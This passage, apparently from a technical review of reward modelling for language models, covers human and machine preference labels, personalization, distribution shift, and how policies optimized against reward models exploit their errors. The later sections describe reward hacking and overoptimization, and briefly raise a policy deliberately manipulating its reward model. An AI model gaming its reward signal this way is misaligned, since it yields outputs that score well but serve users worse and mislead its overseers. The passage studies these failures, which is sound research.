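| Qwen 3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

With 500 prompts, differences of less than about eight points could be chance, so at equal budgets the probe was clearly better for two of the five policies. By 2,500 human labels, direct training had overtaken it for all five. The probe agreed with only 57% to 62% of the human labels in this dataset, and applying it to more pairs cannot add information about people's preferences beyond what was in the original 500 comparisons.

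The study also reports that the method often did about as well as training on 50,000 original labels when it used IPO, a relative of DPO that it describes as more tolerant of errors. But in a control with IPO, policies trained on completely random labels beat those trained on probe labels in 12 of 15 settings, so the quality of the labels cannot have decided the outcome in those tests.

### AI annotators, and the errors they repeat

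The largest projects combine people with AI annotators. Skywork-Reward-V2 started from a pool of 40 million pairs from public datasets. In eight rounds, people labelled a small set of pairs under a strict procedure, and the team tested the current reward model on this set. Where it was wrong or unsure, the system retrieved similar pairs from the pool, up to eight for each mistake. A group of language models labelled these pairs after reading related examples that people had judged. The rounds produced about a million pairs, only some of which people had checked.

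The rest of the work needed no people. Pairs stayed in if their existing label matched the reward model's preference, and the language models judged the others. Another reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified, helped filter the results. This left 26 million pairs, of which people had checked at most about 4%.

That small share had a large effect. In an experiment on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-judged examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without such examples. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model.

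Human judgments, though, were only slightly better than a machine's unless annotators had help checking the responses. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had guidelines for each example, search engines and AI assistants that could run code improved it by 3.2 points.

Written principles reduce the number of human judgments further. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write down what a good response should do, and a language model decides which of two responses follows those principles better. People then write a document instead of making thousands of comparisons. Wen and colleagues suggest using their search to produce the labels for each principle, but add that people would still have to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended. A policy can also be optimized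 too far against a written rubric, just as it can against a reward model.

Their study also gives some indication of how much a leading laboratory still relied on human comparisons in 2025. Anthropic had "production-grade" human labels, which served as the standard for the model's own labels. The team trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on the human labels and the other using a reward model trained on the model's labels. The company's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus then scored their responses. The two assistants were level on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming, where the team suspects the human labels were better. Both reward models learned from 5,000 pairs, so the experiment does not show how many human comparisons go into a released model.

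A common view is that machine labels add volume and pass on knowledge but repeat the annotator's errors. Whether those errors matter depends on their pattern. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, as they do with human raters. But suppose an AI annotator mislabels 20% of pairs, and these are every pair in which the worse answer is longer and more polished. The training data then has no example of a longer, more polished answer losing, so more labels only make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

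There is some evidence that model judges make systematic errors. Galatolo and Beloucif asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge pairs from three datasets. It agreed with 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% of those in UltraFeedback, both of which came from GPT-4, but with only 47.2% of Anthropic's human labels. Noise in the human labels would lower any judge's score, but a probe trained on 500 of them did better, so the labels contained a learnable pattern that the judge missed. The study also used PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. Activations for preferred and rejected responses were clearly separated in a pretrained Llama model, but much of that separation disappeared after standard preference training. This suggests that models trained on mainstream preferences can be poor annotators for other groups, although the study did not test this with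 people from those groups.

Wen and colleagues found a similar limit on Alpaca, where reward models trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 65.2%, practically the same as the 65.5% from human labels. They suspect that the human data GPT-4o learned from limits how well it judges helpfulness.

Machine labels can be better than human ones. In a test by Wen and colleagues, five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written and were right about 60% of the time. A model trained on labels it generated itself reached 80%, the same as one trained on the true answers. The model's labels drew on knowledge that the annotators did not have.

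A machine can also add new information when it has access to facts outside the model. Li and colleagues used programs to check a policy's outputs, comparing its captions with the objects known to be in each photo and its answers with known solutions. They retrained their probe on 3,462 pairs of correct and incorrect outputs. When the new probe chose the best of 16 captions, the hallucination rate was 5.1 points lower than for the policy's default captions, an improvement the earlier probes had not achieved. The same program supplied the labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. The new probe also scored 61.5% on a general benchmark, below the earlier probes' 66.9% and 68.2%. The machine labels still depended on people, who had marked the objects in the photos years earlier.

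### Borrowing other people's comparisons

The sun-loving poetry reader has a different way out if other people's comparisons reveal the kinds of taste that exist. In reward factorization, all users share a small number of component rewards, and each user has a personal set of weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward for user i as

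r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ · φ_J(x, y),

where each φ scores one quality of a response and each λ says how much the user cares about it.

Suppose there are two components, brevity and formality, and response A scores one point higher than B on brevity and two points lower on formality. For a user with weights of 2 and 0.5, A leads by 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, so the user has a 73% chance of choosing A. For a user with weights of 0.5 and 1, A trails by 1.5 points and the chance is 18%.

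The system learns the components from a table of many users' choices on the same pairs of responses. It finds a few patterns that together reproduce the table, much as a film website finds shared tastes in its ratings. The components then stay fixed, and a new user's answers only have to determine J weights. In the experiments, using more than about six components brought little improvement. The system also selects the questions for which its predictions are least certain. With questions selected this way, 15 answers were enough to reach an accuracy that required more than 40 answers to random questions.

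Shenfeld and colleagues tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses, which the system used to estimate their weights, and then chose between GPT-4o's usual answer and a version adapted to them in 15 more pairs. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The components came from simulated users, each played by a language model with two assigned tastes, such as a liking for short or informal answers. The result is more impressive because these components carried over to real people, but their origin also means that the test covered mostly style.

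The 15 answers are what it takes to add one person. The shared part needs much more data, in which several people judge the same pair. Most datasets lack this overlap, and PRISM, with its 1,500 participants, had none, so the researchers had to add about 50 machine-made judgments for each prompt.

Fifteen comparisons also leave the weights uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that a single best estimate for each user makes personalization unreliable, so it keeps a range of plausible weights instead. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses shared components to separate the preferences that most users have in common from those on which they differ. Neither change helps a person whose taste lies outside the components. If no component registers whether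 a poem mentions the sun, the system can't learn a reader's preference about it from any number of answers.

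## How well reward models judge outputs unlike those people rated

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same people, prompts and models as the training data. In use, a reward model may have to score answers on other subjects, in other languages or from newer models, for people whose preferences were not in its training data. This distribution shift lowers accuracy even when nobody has optimized a policy against the scores. The loss ranges from about three points, when only the raters change, to nearly all the accuracy the model gained from training, when the subject changes from mathematics to chat.

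### New raters

Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time (±0.9 points) and the training groups' choices 72.4% of the time (±0.4 points). The reward models had therefore learned mostly shared preferences rather than individual habits.

The groups all came from one team, which OpenAI had recruited and instructed together, so the test covers only a small change in raters. OpenAI also hired new labellers from the same vendors, without the usual screening test. These labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original team did. But that comparison tested the finished policy, not the reward model, and GPT-3 was easy to beat. Neither experiment shows how well the reward model would predict the judgments of people with different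 values or expertise.

### New subjects

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%, ±4.3).

Length may explain much of that success. Always choosing the longer summary matched 62.4% of the labellers' choices on news, compared with 54% to 57% on Reddit posts. However, on a small set of news summaries that several labellers had judged, the reward model matched the majority 80% of the time, while choosing the longer summary matched it only 57.5% of the time. The standard errors are six to eight percentage points, but the gap suggests that what the reward model carried over to news went beyond favouring longer summaries.

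Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one of three public datasets about helpfulness and tested them on the other two, then did the same with three about harmlessness. They mainly studied labels from a weaker model, but their figures imply that even reward models trained on the original labels lose about 5.2 points of accuracy on a new dataset. This is a substantial loss between datasets that are supposed to measure the same quality, given how many extra comparisons it takes to gain five points. Le and colleagues point out that the prompts, raters and sources of responses all differ between datasets, so the subject alone may not be responsible.

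When the subject changes more, a reward model's accuracy can fall almost to the level of guessing. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 97.9% on held-out pairs from the same dataset and 91.8% on mathematics from another benchmark, but 56.3% on chat and code, where guessing would give 50%. Solutions to mathematics problems contain little information about what makes a chat reply helpful, and the failure could not be predicted from the near-perfect accuracy on held-out pairs.

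### New languages

Training a reward model on English comparisons somewhat improves its judgments in other languages. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested this on answers from three Reddit forums, machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Reward models trained on the English originals picked the preferred answer 57% to 68% of the time, depending on the forum and language, compared with 51% to 60% for the base language model. Training on the English labels raised average accuracy from 56% to 62%. Translation errors probably lowered both averages.

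*Relic* (2025) attributes such transfer to the underlying language model's multilingual knowledge. It finds that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable on Indian languages with little available text, which the underlying model presumably knows less well. *mR3* (2025) also reports that existing reward models do worse outside English. Newer reward models have improved. In *CroCo* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model beat the original baselines on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into more than 20 languages.

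Measuring accuracy within one language can miss a reward model's bias towards that language. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to every answer in Thai. The bonus cancels when it compares two Thai answers, so its accuracy on Thai pairs doesn't change. But a policy that can choose its language could collect the bonus by answering in Thai. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested AI evaluators, including four reward models, on the same material in 23 languages and describes a bias of this kind in favour of languages with less available text.

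### Responses from stronger models

There are few direct measurements of how well reward models judge responses from stronger models. The clearest come from Stiennon and colleagues, who had labellers compare pairs of Reddit summaries, each pair from a single policy. The table shows how often the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeller, and how often two labellers agreed with each other.

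| Policy that wrote both summaries | Reward model and labeller | Two labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised | 70.8% (±1.8) | 68.6% (±1.7) |
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised | 69.7% (±1.1) | 70.8% (±2.6) |
| 6.7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 62.3% (±2.1) | 60.4% (±5.9) |

The reward model's agreement with labellers barely changed when the summaries came from a supervised policy five times as large. It fell by about seven points on summaries from the policy trained with reinforcement learning, but the labellers also agreed with one another less often on those, so the pairs may have been harder to judge.

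If labellers' mistakes are independent, the earlier formula for label noise can separate the effect of harder pairs from that of worse judgment by the reward model. Agreement of 60.4% between labellers means that each is right 73% of the time. A reward model that matches 62.3% of their labels is then right on 77% of pairs, compared with 81% for the larger supervised policy. But the agreement figure is uncertain by 5.9 points, which means the 77% could be anywhere from 72% to 91%, so the experiment can't show whether the reward model had become less reliable.

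These summaries were also only partly new to the reward model, because more than 8,000 of its training comparisons were between summaries from earlier policies trained with reinforcement learning. The test is very different from using a reward model to judge a system much more capable than any its raters saw.

The reward model held up better than ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised policies, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

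### Changes that should not matter, and changes that should

When a reward model fails on a new dataset, it is hard to tell which difference from the training data caused the failure. Researchers can isolate the cause by changing one feature of a response and checking whether the model's preference changes as it should.

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 83.7% of the time, close to the 85.6% for a second group of labellers. It also preferred the original summary 97.4% of the time over one with the people's roles swapped, so it was sensitive to meaning, at least on familiar material.

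The reward model was worse than people at recognizing improvements that made a summary shorter. It preferred these edits 66.0% of the time, while people preferred them 76.2% of the time. When an improvement made the summary longer, the rates were 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people.

Simpler edits also fooled the reward models, and the larger model was not always harder to fool. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers had not asked for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the question about two-thirds of the time, while the larger model preferred it only about a quarter of the time. But when choosing between a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the smaller model chose the single title 84.6% of the time and the larger one only 58.4%.

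In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the comparisons in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. They tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models of the time, and all lost accuracy. Among seven of these models, the one with the best original score no longer came first under 18 of the 28 changes.

The benchmark's mathematics questions have a flaw. The correct solution always gives the final answer in a typeset box, while the wrong solution always gives it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%, so some of the original accuracy evidently came from recognising the format.

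Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations. The table shows its accuracy before and after the changes, and the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing alone.

| Part of RewardBench | Original | After all changes | Points lost to paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
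| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

The paraphrasing column is the better guide to ordinary use, because several of the other changes were deliberately adversarial. One added the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct program and "# good" after every line of a faulty one. The losses from paraphrasing may also be somewhat overstated, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and could have changed the meaning of some responses. However, accuracy reflects only changes in ranking. Some alterations left the ranking intact but changed the scores a great deal, which matters when a policy learns from the scores.

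### How a shortcut forms

A reward model learns whichever features distinguished the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Some of those features are shortcuts, which predict preference among the rated responses but not in general. Common examples are length, formatting and a confident tone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes how a reward model can learn to favour length when annotators prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. Wu and colleagues argue that reward models are especially prone to such errors because human judgments are expensive, which keeps training sets small.

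Razin and colleagues derived how one comparison changes the score of a response nobody rated. If training adjusts only the final layer's weights, a small step changes the score by

Δr(new) = η · g · h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)],

where h is the list of activations for a response, η is the step size and g is the probability the reward model had given to the wrong choice. The new response gains if its activations line up better with those of the preferred response than with those of the rejected one.

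Suppose there are only two activations, for accuracy and length. The preferred response has the values (1, 3) and the rejected one (0, 1), so the difference is (1, 2). A long, inaccurate response with the values (0, 5) gains 0 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 10 units of reward, while a short, accurate one with the values (1, 1) gains only 3. Training on this comparison raises the reward for length twice as much as the reward for accuracy, though the rater may have cared only about accuracy. Correcting this requires comparisons in which a short, accurate response beats a long, inaccurate one.

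The same rule explains why reward models often transfer well. A paraphrase or translation has similar activations to the original, so it gets a similar reward even if it shares no words with it. Razin and colleagues tested this with responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement. Reward models trained to prefer agreement ranked every paraphrased pair correctly.

Models that used a policy's own probabilities as the score, as DPO does implicitly, judged only about 2% of the paraphrases correctly. Training had raised the probability of particular words, which can lower the score of other words with the same meaning. Yet these models did at least as well as ordinary reward models when the subject changed, so robustness to rewording is a poor guide to robustness on a new subject.

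Most training adjusts the whole network, which also changes its activations. Le and colleagues suspect that the activations come to reflect peculiarities of the training dataset. They trained reward models on a weaker model's labels and found that penalising changes to the activations recovered about one point of accuracy on the other datasets. This supports their explanation, although the models did not regain most of the lost accuracy.

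### When length stops helping

A small example shows how a shortcut can be harmless in the training data and harmful elsewhere. Let L be the length of a response in hundreds of words, and suppose its true quality is

q(L) = 4L − L².

Suppose a response's quality depends on its length, rising to 4 at 200 words, then falling to 3 at 300 and 0 at 400. People have rated only responses of fewer than 100 words, with lengths spread evenly over that range. The reward model can learn only a straight line, r(L) = wL, where L is the length in words.

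Among the rated responses, the longer of any two is always better, and the best-fitting slope is about w = 3. This line ranks every pair of short responses correctly, so held-out accuracy is perfect apart from the raters' mistakes. But the line gives a 200-word response a score of 6 and a 400-word response a score of 12, although the 200-word response has a quality of 4 and the 400-word response has a quality of 0. For any two responses of between 200 and 400 words, the reward model gives the worse one the higher score.

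More comparisons of short responses would only make the estimated slope of 3 more precise. With the same raters' standard, the best slope would be about −2 if the rated responses had between 200 and 400 words, and 0 if their lengths were spread evenly from 0 to 400 words.

Real summaries show a weaker version of this pattern. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that adding 100 characters to news summaries would raise labellers' ratings on a seven-point scale by 0.30 to 1.28 points for policies whose summaries averaged fewer than 180 characters, and by 0.14 to 0.37 points for sources that averaged 300 or more. Extra length tended to help less as summaries got longer, but it did not lower ratings at these lengths.

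### Why unlimited labels may not be enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the general form of this argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the true human reward exactly. Training then finds the best available approximation, which depends on the distribution of the training data.

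Let θ_old be the weights with the lowest expected loss on the labelled distribution, and θ_new the weights with the lowest expected loss on the outputs the reward model will have to judge. By definition,

loss_new(θ_old) ≥ loss_new(θ_new).

In the length example, θ_old is the slope of 3, and θ_new is the slope of −2 for responses of 200 to 400 words. With few labels, the trained weights differ from θ_old by chance. More labels from the old distribution bring the weights closer to θ_old but don't change the distance between θ_old and θ_new. Beyond some point, further comparisons therefore stop improving accuracy on the new outputs, even if accuracy on the old ones is still rising. Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the existing comparisons to resemble the new outputs.

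The inequality doesn't determine the size of the gap, which could be negligible for a large network and vanishes under certain conditions. If the reward model in the length example could also learn a term in L², it could learn the whole curve from unlimited comparisons of short responses, including the decline after 200 words. More generally, a reward model that can represent the true reward doesn't have to trade accuracy on one kind of response for accuracy on another. If every possible response also has some chance of appearing in the data (full support), unlimited labels lead to the right scores everywhere.

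Neither condition is easy to meet. Even a very flexible network gives each response a single score, so it can't reproduce circular preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the dataset contains mostly the first two comparisons, the best fit ranks A first and C last, so it wrongly predicts that people prefer A to C. A different mix of pairs would produce a different ranking. Averaging over raters with conflicting tastes can create circular preferences even if each rater is consistent.

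Language models have full support, meaning that they give every possible response a probability above zero, but this is of little practical use when the probabilities are tiny. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues was 14 nats from its reference policy, so its typical summary was about e^14, or 1.2 million, times as probable under the final policy as under the reference policy. A sample of 65,000 comparisons from the reference policy would probably include few summaries of that kind. With so few examples, a more flexible reward model has more ways to fit the rated responses and still be wrong about the rest.

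## What happens when a policy is optimized against the reward model

Optimizing a policy against a reward model systematically exploits the reward model's errors. It makes high-scoring outputs more common, and an output can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. New raters, subjects and languages can also lower the reward model's accuracy, but they run into its errors only by chance.

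Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example with three possible responses to one prompt.

| Response | Share under the reference policy | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Quality is the probability that a response is acceptable. The spurious feature is a trait that correlated with preferred responses in the training comparisons, such as a confident tone. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the spurious feature, so response A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

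On pairs of different responses from the reference policy, this reward model would pick the better one 92% of the time. It ranks a pair wrongly only when the pair includes C, which is rare. If C happened to become twice as common, average quality would fall only from 0.743 to 0.736.

Optimization has a much larger effect. The exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The table shows what happens as the penalty β gets weaker.

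| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Quality rises at first because most of the probability moves from B to A. Once B has almost disappeared, the policy can gain more reward only by moving probability from A to C. C's reward is only 0.02 points higher than A's, but with β = 0.002 that difference multiplies the odds of C relative to A by e^10, or about 22,000. As β falls from 0.03 to 0.002, the average reward rises by only 0.02 while quality falls by more than half.

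### Early results with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern in 2020 with an early version of their reward model for summaries. They trained a series of policies with PPO, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers' preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with those preferences. One of the policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the policies they finally used.

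The reward model was still a better optimization target than ROUGE, a word-counting measure. When the researchers used best-of-n to maximize ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

Bai and colleagues devised a test that needed no new human judgments. They split their comparisons into two halves of about 70,000 each and trained separate reward models on each half. They then optimized policies against the first reward model and scored the outputs with the second, as one checks for overfitting with a test set. The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples (its own responses, which need no human labels). After that, the first reward model gave higher average scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

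The gap between the two scores probably understates the problem. If both reward models learned from their halves of the data to reward length, the test would not detect the error. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may share failures. When crowdworkers judged snapshots from another training run, the policy improved a great deal, but not by the amount the reward model predicted.

The team also saw overoptimization in ordinary use. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. The labeling method made this worse. Crowdworkers trying to provoke the assistant picked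 the more harmful of two answers and continued the conversation from there, so the data contained little information about what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like.

### Formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold reward model, which let them measure the whole curve of reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and reference policies. Bai and colleagues had found that proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d during much of training. Their proposed explanation was that for a small change in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square.

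Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold reward, measured as the gain over the reference policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method, so their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

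The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

d = a / 2b,

where the gold reward is a²/4b. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

where the gold reward is b·d. The table works these out for made-up coefficients. One unit of gold reward is about one standard deviation of the gold model's scores.

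| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.25) | Reinforcement learning (a = 0.6, b = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 16 nats | 148 nats |

With these numbers, best-of-n peaks at about 147 samples. At 60,000 samples, or 10 nats, it has lost about a third of its gain. Losing all of it would take 16 nats, or some 24 million samples, so best-of-n rarely gets that far in practice, but reinforcement learning can.

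The reinforcement learning peak is also more sensitive to b. If b is 10% smaller, the KL divergence at the peak rises from 4 to 4.9 nats for best-of-n, but from 20 to 35 nats for reinforcement learning. A modest error in b would therefore give a poor estimate of when to stop training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula fit the new results. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker, because they chose it after seeing all the data and checked only that a fit to the early part of each curve predicted the later part. That formula also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, although that reward grew roughly in proportion to d.

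These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with rewards of 0.90 and −0.34. With 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment, and it scored the pothole definition above the sponge.

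### What moves the peak

The gold reward peaked higher when the proxy reward model was larger. Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fitted every size, and only b changed, falling as the proxy grew. Early gains at a given distance were therefore about the same for every proxy, and a larger one mainly delayed the decline. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients changed less regularly.

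A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical, even though one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. These results are weak evidence about what a far more capable policy would do, because they cover only two sizes, both small by current standards.

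The optimization method also matters. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther than best-of-n did to produce the same gain or loss. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of distance. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

The most surprising result is that gold reward in these experiments depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The three-response example behaves similarly, since β determines how far the policy moves along a fixed path.

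A penalty can still help limit optimization if someone knows where to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other runs. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each step. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

### Why noise slows the gains and unfamiliar outputs reverse them

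Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects to consider which ones could produce their curves.

The mildest is the regressional effect, which comes from random noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting outputs with a high proxy reward then also selects lucky noise, and the expected gain in gold reward is

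gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.5, the gold reward rises by two-thirds of any gain in the proxy reward, so a three-point gain in the proxy reward raises the gold reward by two points. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate the improvement, but more optimization never makes the policy worse.

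Gold reward did fall in the experiments, so something else must have caused the drop. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal effect, in which a relationship that held among the rated outputs no longer holds among extreme ones, as happened with the earlier reward model trained only on short responses. On this reading, noise accounts for the gap between the slope of the proxy reward and the coefficient a, and failures outside the labelled distribution account for most of b. The fall in b with larger reward models would then reflect better generalization. This interpretation fits the curves, but the experiments did not test it separately.

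In a causal effect, the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The researchers expected this effect to act much like noise. In an adversarial effect, the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the formulas might fail for systems that can.

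### Rare but enormous errors

Noise that occasionally takes extreme values can do more harm than slowing the gains. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as a response's true utility plus an error, and examines what happens to the policy when the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

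Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability that the reward model's error exceeds t is 1/t². One response in a million then has an error above 1,000, and the average error among those responses is 2,000. A policy that copies the reference policy 99% of the time and produces one of those rare responses the other 1% raises its average proxy reward by about 20 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead uses responses with errors above a million, it needs only one in 100,000 for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. Almost all the policy's responses are no better than before, so the gain comes from errors alone, and a KL penalty barely offsets it.

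The same strategy requires a large KL divergence when errors have light tails. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the utility of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

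To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and chatbot responses, then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The reward distributions looked mostly light-tailed. The best sequence they found scored about 1.9 points above the average response, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only 0.02 points.

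This result makes extreme errors an unlikely explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, although the test covered only two models and measured rewards rather than errors. Optimization may still be unsafe, because the guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real reward models meet that condition. In the three-response example, the rewards are bounded and so have no heavy tail, but quality still collapses because the worst response has the largest error.

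### When gold reward does not fall

A reward model can be wrong without causing a decline in true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. This proxy still ranks all outputs correctly, so using it for best-of-n sampling never does systematic harm.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways in which gold reward can respond to more optimization. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. To see what decides between them for best-of-n, let u be the percentile of a response's proxy reward among the reference policy's outputs, written as a fraction, and let g(u) be the average gold reward at that percentile. The expected gold reward with n samples is

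G(n) = ∫ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

More samples shift the weight towards higher percentiles. If g never falls as u rises, G can't fall as the number of samples grows, however noisy the reward model is on individual responses. If higher-scoring responses are better on average up to some percentile and worse beyond it, G can rise and then fall.

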